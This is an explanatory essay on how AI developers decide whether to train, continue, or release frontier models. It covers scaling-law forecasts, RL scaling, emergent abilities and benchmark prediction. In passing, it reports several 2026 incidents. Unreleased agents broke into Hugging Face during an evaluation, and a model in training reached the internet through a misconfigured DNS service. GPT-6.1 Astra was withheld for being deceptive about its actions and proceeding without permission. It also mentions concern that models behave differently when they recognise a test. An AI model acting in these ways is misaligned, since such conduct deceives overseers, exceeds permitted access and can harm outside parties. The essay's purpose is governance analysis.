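# Deciding whether to train an AI model before its capabilities can be measured

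## The decisions between planning a model and releasing it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at least about as capable as the best existing ones. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main worries are that these models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escape their developers' control. Developers can't test whether a model is dangerous until it exists, so a developer that wants to avoid ever building a dangerous one has to rely on forecasts when deciding whether to train it. A developer that trains first and decides about release afterwards can use test results, but if the model is dangerous, the developer has already built it.

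Months of work lie between those two positions, and the developer could stop at several points along the way.

### From plan to release

The developer first decides how many parameters the model will have (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), what data it will learn from, and how much computing to use. Staff train small trial versions to compare training setups. They also estimate how the full-size model will perform using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of computing used to train it.

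Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest phase. Software splits a huge body of text and code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

The average error in these predictions is the loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the error on that token is −ln *p*, and over *N* tokens

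L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e^L, and is easier to picture. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, called perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Engineers can track loss throughout the training run, long before the model is useful.

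Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. *Effective* compute also accounts for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, a run that uses it has twice the effective compute of a run of the same size that uses the old method. Developers know a run's raw compute roughly in advance, which makes it convenient for rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with models under the EU's AI Act, relies on legal compute thresholds.

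During the run, engineers regularly save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints let them resume training after a hardware failure, but each one is also a working model that people can test or steal.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs, so developers post-train it. Some of post-training consists of showing the model good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. RL tasks often involve running code and using tools, so the model takes actions on a computer, which it does not do in pretraining. That difference explains why a set of OpenAI safety guidelines from September 2026, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, dealt only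 with RL training.

Next, the developer's own staff start using the model, and later outsiders get access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. It counts release to certain users and use on certain real-world tasks as deployment, so by its definition internal use is already deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. Internal deployment is a big step because, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the same OpenAI post, staff can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

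### What a developer measures

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A capability is something the model can do when people prompt it well, give it tools and fine-tune it, whether or not it normally does so. Alignment concerns what the model does in practice, such as whether it stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its own actions. Most formal policies are about capability, but the best-documented withheld model of 2026, described below, failed on alignment.

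Some developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. One way it can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

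The Critical rule requires safeguards while the model is still under development, so tests of the finished model come too late to show whether they are needed. The developer therefore has to test checkpoints during training or forecast the model's capabilities.

Companies differ on whether they commit to conditions for halting a model's development, its deployment, or both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

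### Five decisions

Between plan and release the developer says yes or no at least five times.

| Decision | Evidence in hand | Already spent | Harm already possible | What the developer could take back after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining | Earlier models, small trial runs, a forecast of the loss; nothing from this model | Staff time, data preparation, trial runs, commitments to chips and power | None from this model | Nearly everything: it can stop the run and turn the chips to other work |
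| Continue pretraining | The loss so far; tests of checkpoints that have had no proper post-training | The compute used up to that point | Theft or leak of a checkpoint | The rest of the budget; it can delete its checkpoints, but a thief's copy would survive |
| Start a large RL run | The final pretraining loss; tests of the pretrained model after light fine-tuning; smaller RL runs | All of pretraining | Theft of a pretrained model that the thief could fine-tune | The RL result; the pretrained model survives as a separate copy |
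| Allow internal use | Tests of this model's abilities and behaviour; records of its actions in training | Nearly the whole training budget, plus testing | Theft of the finished model; damage by the model itself if it got out of its test environment | Staff access, but not data that the model has already sent out |
| Release | All of the above, plus experience from internal use | The whole cost of development | Theft; unauthorised actions inside the company's own systems | Hosted access, but not published weights or answers that users already have |

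The column on harm has changed the most in recent years. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) already warned that merely developing a high-risk system could do damage if the system leaked, was stolen, or caused harm in internal use. It recommended risk assessments before development, drawing on earlier models and expert forecasts. All of those routes involve a person taking or using the model. In 2026, two systems that OpenAI had not released to anyone caused trouble while still in training or testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. In September, according to IT之家, a research model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service (the system that translates internet names into addresses).

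Some of this can be reversed if people act fast. After these incidents, OpenAI built a control that can cut off the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control limits further damage but doesn't undo what a model did in the minutes before somebody noticed.

The basic difficulty is that a developer learns more about a model as it spends more on it, so it knows least when cancelling would cost the least. By the time it can test the finished model directly, it has paid for nearly all of it, and someone could already have stolen a copy.

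Formal reviews are unevenly spaced along this path. In OpenAI's three-stage scheme, they take place when a model leaves research and when it leaves the company, so pretraining and RL, which both belong to the research stage, come before the first review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, addresses part of that gap by saying that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a review even earlier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

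### Evidence about other models, and about this one

Before a training run, a developer has measurements only of other models, so any conclusion about the planned model assumes that it will follow the same pattern. After the run, the developer can measure the model itself and no longer needs that assumption.

Even after testing a model, the developer still has to assume that the tests brought out what the model can do, and that it will behave in use as it did under test. Forecasts depend on the same assumptions because they start from the test scores of earlier models, which have the same faults. A forecast therefore normally carries the errors of testing plus an error of extrapolation. There may be exceptions, because testing may itself get harder as models improve. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking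 whether models do.

Evidence about a model's capabilities improves gradually, not all at once when training ends. A rival's latest release is only distantly related to the finished model, and the developer's own previous model is closer. A small trial run using the same recipe may be closer still. A checkpoint from late in the run shares the finished model's data, design and most of its training, though the finished model may still behave unexpectedly. A pretrained model with a little fine-tuning lacks only what a large RL run would add. At each step, the argument depends less on its first premise.

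However, a close predecessor's test results don't always predict how a new model will behave. GPT-6 Astra did well on alignment tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra, which came less than a month later, did worse when OpenAI tested it in September 2026.

Tests of a finished model can miss failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. Those evaluations had tested the model directly, but they did not resemble the work staff gave it. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and then restored limited use. If it had released the model publicly after the original evaluations, customers would probably have found the failures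 instead.

### Forgoing, delaying, stopping and withholding

People use the word "pause" for many kinds of decisions, which differ in whether the model ever exists and in what the developer can learn while waiting.

A developer that forgoes a training run for good decides never to build that model. Clear cases are hard to find. The closest recent statement is OpenAI's, from November 2026, that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control over the future. This condition covers a whole class of future systems and doesn't commit the company to giving up any particular run. It would let the company go ahead if it came to believe that humanity could keep control, so in practice it works as an indefinite delay.

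A developer can delay a training run without changing the plan for it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced such a delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the run was postponed by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights (its parameters) and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and it did not affect models already on sale. Amodei called it substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. During a delay, developers can improve safeguards and learn from tests of other models, but they cannot measure the delayed model because it does not exist yet.

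A developer that stops training partway through keeps a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the partly trained model. It can resume training later, as OpenAI did after an 11-day halt in September to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, or abandon the run. If it abandons the run, someone still has to secure or delete the checkpoint. The compute already used can't be recovered in either case.

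Withholding a finished model prevents harm from outside users but doesn't prevent theft. A promise not to release the model doesn't rule out internal use, so a company that announces it has withheld a model should also say whether it is running that model internally.

### A new RL run on an old model

The most awkward case is an RL run on a model that has already been pretrained. OpenAI faced this case after it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company did so because the model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. The Journal also reported that OpenAI hoped to use the same pretrained model for further RL runs and build later GPT-6 models from it. OpenAI halted some training in the same month, September, but the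 Journal reported that the halt concerned other models.

Starting that new run looks like a decision about both training and an existing model. The model it would produce does not exist yet, so declining would mean forgoing a run in the full sense. But the developer has far better evidence than at the start of pretraining. It can test the pretrained model directly, and it knows that GPT-6.1 Astra, which went through RL from the same starting point, showed two specific faults. It can also try the new RL recipe at small scale first, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company doing in August before its largest planned RL run.

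The definition of capability also leaves no natural boundary between measuring a model and training a new one. If a capability is anything a model can do after good prompting, tools *and fine-tuning*, then some of what an RL run brings out was already there. A short RL run seems to measure the pretrained model, while a huge one seems to make a different model. The most useful dividing line is probably the budget. Training that a thief with stolen weights could plausibly afford counts as elicitation, and a run that the developer has to plan and pay for as a major project counts as training. That line is a convention, and it moves as computing gets cheaper.

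A developer that decides against a large reinforcement learning (RL) run avoids creating a stronger model. But it still has a pretrained model that a thief could take and improve on a smaller budget, so it has to secure those weights as though someone had already done that cheaper training. The developer also can't use the pretraining loss to determine how much the large run would improve the model, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, while RL rewards it for finishing tasks.

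## Predicting a large training run from smaller ones

Before committing to a large pretraining run, a developer can train a series of much smaller models and use their losses to predict the large model's loss. This works because loss falls smoothly as compute rises, over a very wide range. If every run follows the same recipe, a curve fitted to the small runs should also pass near the large one. The main difficulty is that several curves can fit the small runs equally well but predict different losses for the large run.

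### Building the ladder

Engineers often call the series of small runs a scaling ladder. The developer first fixes the mix of text, the model's architecture, and the learning schedule, which sets how much the training algorithm adjusts the parameters at each stage of the run. It then chooses several compute budgets, each a few times bigger than the last, and trains at least one model at each.

At every budget they have to divide the compute between a bigger model and more text. Total compute is roughly

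C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used this formula to study Pythia, a family of small public language models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens in training, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²² operations.

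Two early papers gave different advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that loss follows a smooth power law in model size, data and compute. Its results implied that a developer with a fixed budget should train a larger model for fewer steps. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that many large models had been trained on too little text, and that developers should increase parameters and tokens in proportion. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng et al., 2025) describes Hoffmann's result as a refinement of Kaplan's.

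Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer with 100 times the compute trains a model with 10 times the parameters on 10 times the tokens. The rule matters for the small runs too, because Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a law in terms of compute alone describes runs that divide their compute optimally between parameters and tokens. A small run that divides it poorly has a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved, which distorts the fit.

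Finally, staff measure the loss of every model on the same held-out text, meaning text that they kept out of training, and fit the formula

L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−b)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C.
- L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: several different words can reasonably come next.
- a is how far the loss is above L0 when C = 1, so its value depends on the unit of compute.
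- b is how quickly that excess shrinks. If b is 0.15, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.15), or 71%, of the excess.

Software searches for the values of L0, a and b that together give the smallest errors. If the staff already knew L0, they could instead subtract it from each loss and plot the logarithms, since log(L − L0) = log a − b × log C is a straight line. To forecast the planned run's loss, they put its compute into the formula.

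### Two fits that agree on the small runs

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained two small models, the second with ten times the compute of the first, and their losses are 1.00 and 0.883. It wants to predict a run with 1,000 times the compute of the smallest. If C counts compute in units of the smallest run, both of these curves match the data:

Fit 1: L = 0.60 + 0.40 × C^(−0.15)

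Fit 2: L = 0.65 + 0.35 × C^(−0.176)

| Compute (C) | Loss under Fit 1 | Loss under Fit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.754 |

The curves differ because two measurements can't determine three constants. For almost any plausible L0, the developer can find values of a and b that fit both points. Another run at C = 3 wouldn't help much, because the curves are less than 0.001 apart there.

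The curves are so flat at C = 1,000 that a gap of 0.012 in loss corresponds to about a twofold difference in compute. Fit 2 predicts a loss of 0.742 only at C ≈ 2,000. If the developer planned its safeguards around Fit 2 and Fit 1 turned out to be right, it would get a model that it had expected to require about twice as much compute.

A run at C = 100 could distinguish between the curves if random variation between runs is well below 0.005. It would cost a tenth as much as the planned run.

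The choice of runs affects the result in real studies too. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) fits a simpler law, without L0, to small models between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and warns that the law's form depends on the range of compute and the set of learning curves. A law without L0 implies that loss would fall to zero with enough compute, so it can describe the loss well only over a limited range.

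### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known public test of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured their losses on internal company code that was not in the training data, and fitted the formula above to the results. OpenAI reported that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", but it did not publish the size of the error or GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't check the claim in detail.

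OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's results. It could have made the same forecast earlier, but this one didn't inform the decision to start.

The company also predicted how well GPT-4 would write code, using HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as α × C^(−k), where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. It based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered them before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty for smaller models. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than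 predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI could include only problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Otherwise the pass rate would be zero and its logarithm undefined. So a developer can't use this method to predict abilities that its small models never show, which may be the ones it worries about most.

OpenAI described Hindsight Neglect as a task on which performance was hard to predict. It tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Among smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A developer extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

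Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They set aside the Pythia model trained with the most compute and predicted its scores on two sets of maths problems, using only models trained with less compute and a formula with the same shape as the one for loss. On grade-school problems, the forecasts from compute became reliable once the fit included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Without such a model, the error grew and the fitted constants were unstable. At best, the relative error in −ln(pass rate) was about 10%. If the true pass rate were 37%, an error of that size would put the forecast between 33% and 41%.

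A factor of 100 is much less than the 1,000 that OpenAI achieved on HumanEval, possibly because OpenAI built its small runs to be predictable, while Schaeffer and colleagues relied on partly trained checkpoints of public models. For planning, I'd trust the smaller factor more because anyone can repeat the Pythia test. A developer using the smaller factor would use about 1% of the planned run's compute for its largest trial.

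### What breaks the extrapolation

All of these fits assume that the large run is a bigger copy of the small ones. That stops being true if the developer changes the training recipe.

If the developer adds more code or scientific papers to the training text, a and b change, because some kinds of text are more useful than others for learning to predict the held-out text. The old curve then no longer applies. The developer can train a new ladder on the new mix with fairly little compute, but it can't do that for data it obtains only halfway through the large run.

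A new architecture can reach a lower loss with the same number of operations, in which case the old curve would underestimate the model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for such shifts across thousands of open models from many developers. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining compute. The estimates held for later models to within about two percentage points on four of six benchmarks. On competition maths, newer models exceeded the estimated score more often than expected. They also warn that a new recipe or architecture could raise scores at the same compute, and the curve would then have to be fitted again.

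The learning schedule matters because the adjustments to the parameters usually get smaller towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't been through this, so its loss is higher than that of a finished model with the same compute. To get 14 comparable models from a single run, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used 5 billion tokens at each of 14 points to shrink the adjustments. If a developer changes the schedule for its large run, perhaps because the old one made training unstable, it can no longer predict the result from its small runs.

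Running out of data is harder to spot in advance because small runs don't need much. Under Hoffmann's rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 1,000 times the compute needs about 32 times the tokens. If the largest trial used half a trillion tokens, the full run would need about 16 trillion. A developer with only 8 trillion good tokens would have to repeat text, use worse text, or train a larger model on less text than the rule recommends. Any of these would probably leave the loss above the curve. The developer could test for this by restricting the data in its small runs in the same way.

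### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

In RL, researchers usually track the pass rate on held-out problems instead of the loss on text. A pass rate can't go above 1, so its curve must eventually flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed this law:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the researchers' own recipe, so a run makes 80% of the total gain with twice C_mid and 90% with three times C_mid.

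To test the law, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) and got a ceiling of 0.645. When they continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law like the one for pretraining did much worse on the same run. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards, and 0.74 when fitted from 5,000. It gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to a later part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, and by then a developer has paid for more than half the run.

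Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, but changing the recipe could move the ceiling much more. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot, and the researchers' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A developer therefore needs new trial runs whenever it changes its RL method, even if the change looks like a minor engineering detail.

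Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same problem in real RL runs as in the invented example above. They compared Khatri's law with a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as the fit covered. The scores of a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the simpler law. The scores of a model trained on maths and code began to flatten, as Khatri's law predicts, so the simpler law overestimated its later scores. Forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning.

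They also offer a theoretical explanation, in which RL mainly makes a model more likely to choose strategies that work. As the probability of choosing a good strategy rises, either formula approximates the curve over a short stretch. The proof relies on strong simplifications, such as a single training problem, but it suggests why a good fit isn't much evidence about what happens further along the curve.

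Tan and colleagues used RL to train models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems. Using only the results from models of up to 32 billion parameters, they closely predicted how quickly the 72-billion model would learn. The training barely helped with coding or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Repeating the same training problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but repeating them 100 times led to overfitting, where a model does well on its training problems and worse on new ones.

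These tests all extrapolate less far than the pretraining forecasts. Khatri and colleagues checked predictions at two to three times the compute covered by the fit, as did Cheng and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI's RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI's by a similar amount from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A developer planning another jump of that size would extrapolate several times further than these researchers have tested, and probably on tasks other than maths.

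Shen and colleagues studied how pretraining relates to RL performance. They pretrained small models, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of chess games, and then used RL to teach some of them to solve chess puzzles. For the same amount of RL compute, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher on the puzzles. When the RL compute was large, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by puzzle score. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

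So pretraining loss can help a developer choose which pretrained model to put through RL. Once the developer has run RL on several models from the same family, pretraining loss can also help predict the score after RL. Even then, Shen and colleagues could estimate the ceiling only for their 20-million-parameter models, because the others hadn't trained long enough for their scores to level off.

They also estimated the best way to divide a total budget between pretraining and RL. The share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These are tiny chess models, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. If the trend holds there, developers will spend a growing share of their compute on RL as models grow, and they are worse at forecasting RL than pretraining.

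## Why predicted loss does not settle what a model can do

Even if a developer's small runs let it predict the exact loss of its planned model before training, say 0.76, it still has to judge whether a model with that loss could carry out a cyberattack or help a novice make a dangerous virus, because nobody has a formula for working that out from the loss.

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens are easy to predict. In a program, a model can usually guess closing brackets, indentation and repeated variable names. Suppose that 1% of the tokens decide whether the program works, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The probability the model gives to the right token in those places rises from about 5% to about 37%, which could make a model useful for programming when it wasn't before. The overall loss falls by only 0.02, the same amount as if the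 model had become slightly better at the easy tokens and no better at the hard ones.

The textbook author Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but he finds it fascinating how well loss tracks the performance people perceive. A developer can therefore expect a model with a lower loss to be better overall, but can't tell from the loss which tasks the model will be able to do.

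### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a set of short arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump on the same problems at about 10²³ operations. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, but Google's much larger PaLM model beat guessing.

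This definition depends on how people test the smaller models. A small model that solves one problem in a thousand usually looks incapable on a test with a hundred problems.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring methods cause many of the jumps in models' measured abilities. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the expected text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for getting some digits of a sum right, its scores improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, they found that the small models had low but measurable accuracy. They also produced apparent emergent abilities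 in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a task with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing *n* steps without an error is

P = pⁿ

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of finishing 5 steps | Chance of finishing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
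| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 97% | 86% | 40% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 97% is a modest improvement, but it makes the model about ten times as likely to complete a 30-step task. A model with an 80% success rate on each step would probably fail all of a hundred attempts at the task, and its testers might conclude that it has no ability.

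A model that gets each of a task's n independent steps right with probability p completes the task with probability P = pⁿ, so −ln P = n × (−ln p). If the error on each step falls smoothly with compute, so does −ln P, which is why OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores used the logarithm of the pass rate.

The same formula also limits how much of an abrupt jump scoring can explain. Let p be the chance of getting one step right and P the chance of getting the whole task right, and suppose −ln p falls as a × C^(−b), where C is compute. For P to rise from 4% to 40%, −ln P has to fall by a factor of about 3.5, so compute has to rise by a factor of 3.5^(1/b). The number of steps cancels out, so a longer task becomes feasible later, but its score doesn't climb any more abruptly. If b is 0.3, the climb from 4% to 40% takes about 65 times the compute, and if b is 0.15 it takes about 4,000 times.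 In their 2025 study of the Pythia models, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between about 0.12 and 0.375 on grade-school maths. To make the same climb within a tenfold increase in compute, a score would need an exponent above 0.5. Harsh scoring hides early progress, but a jump that abrupt also requires the model to improve unusually fast at the individual steps.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some evidence for such jumps. Among models with the same training text, tokeniser and architecture, those with equal loss did about equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, even under smooth scoring rules. A developer could use such a value for forecasting only after some model had crossed it, and only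 for models trained on the same recipe.

### An attacker gets no partial credit

For a safety decision, P matters more than the smooth curve for p, because malware that is 29/30 finished doesn't work. A developer that wants to know whether a model can complete an attack needs to forecast P, even though p is much easier to forecast.

Small errors in predicted per-step accuracy become large errors in the predicted chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task requires 30 correct steps, and a developer forecasts that its model will be 95% accurate on each one. If that forecast is correct to within two percentage points, which most people would consider excellent, the chance of finishing the task is anywhere from 11% to 40%.

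The steps of a real task aren't independent either. If a model is 90% accurate at each step but notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 95%, which raises its chance of finishing from 4% to 21%. But a model that misunderstands the goal at the start may fail every later step, even if it is good at each one on its own. A developer can measure these effects only by running whole tasks.

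How dangerous a pass rate is also depends on how many times someone can try, so the same rate can be alarming in one field and tolerable in another. A model with a 4% chance of success has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. An attacker looking for a software flaw can often retry with little effort and see when an attempt has worked. Someone trying to grow a virus may lose weeks on each failure and may not know what went wrong.

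Partial credit also requires someone to break the task into steps beforehand. Researchers can do this for arithmetic, where each digit is a natural step. It is harder for a cyberattack that can take many routes, and impossible for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test. Researchers often find the smooth measure after a jump in performance has drawn their attention to the task.

The 2023 argument suggests that developers can get earlier warnings by testing the component skills separately, giving partial credit, and running enough attempts to detect a pass rate of 0.1% instead of recording zero. Even then, a low score isn't evidence that the ability is far away. In the table above, a model whose success rate on each step rises from 80% to 97% goes from almost never finishing the task to finishing it 40% of the time.

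### From compute to test scores

Researchers have had trouble predicting even ordinary benchmark scores from compute. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the cause by testing five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final score, and found that each step weakened the relationship between the result and compute.

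Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict mainly because they also depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and the closest wrong option 25%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 40% but the wrong option 45%, so it gets the question wrong despite assigning the correct answer a higher probability. To predict the score, a developer would have to forecast how the probability of each plausible wrong answer changes with scale, and those probabilities fluctuate much more than the probability of the correct answer.

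In the Pythia study described earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also tested the models on problems where the model writes out its own answer. They used 128 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. For each problem, they estimated the probability that at least one of *k* attempts would be correct, for *k* up to 10,000.

Of the three formulas compared, the simplest used only compute. It needed a trial model with at least about a thirtieth of the target model's compute to forecast 10,000 attempts, compared with a hundredth to forecast one. The relative error was also larger.

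A formula that treated parameters and training tokens separately fitted the existing models more closely than the compute formula did, but it didn't predict the largest Pythia model much better. The two formulas also gave different limits for the pass rate on single attempts at GSM8K. The compute formula had a floor of about 2 in −ln(pass rate), so, taken literally, the pass rate would never exceed about 14%, however much compute a developer used. The formula with parameters and tokens had a floor of 3.87, which corresponds to a maximum pass rate of about 2%.

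GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023. OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training data, so this score isn't directly comparable with the Pythia ceilings, but GPT-4 was also a much better-trained model. The ceilings applied to adding compute to the Pythia recipe, and developers changed that recipe.

The last formula used the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. Its constants barely changed when the researchers fitted it only to models with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, so it seems to describe a more stable relationship. Its overall forecasting error was still similar to that of the other formulas. A developer also can't use it directly before a training run, because it needs the planned model's own probabilities, which the developer would have to forecast first. For a dangerous task, somebody would also have to write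 down a correct solution, which might itself be what the developer wants to keep from spreading.

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach and compared about 7,000 models that developers had already finished and post-trained. At 10²⁴ operations, their S-shaped curves for the score that only the top 2% of models exceed gave these results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
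| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across academic subjects | 56% |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% |

A developer with a budget of 10²⁴ operations could read its likely best result from the table. The table is less useful to a frontier developer, because the example run in the first section used about 300 times as many operations.

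The main tests covered four periods between 2022 and March 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to one period and checked it against the next, typically about three months later. To avoid extrapolating, they checked only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods. The results therefore suggest that a curve can stay valid for new models similar in size to earlier ones, but they don't show that it works for a model larger than any in the data, which is the case a developer faces before a frontier run.

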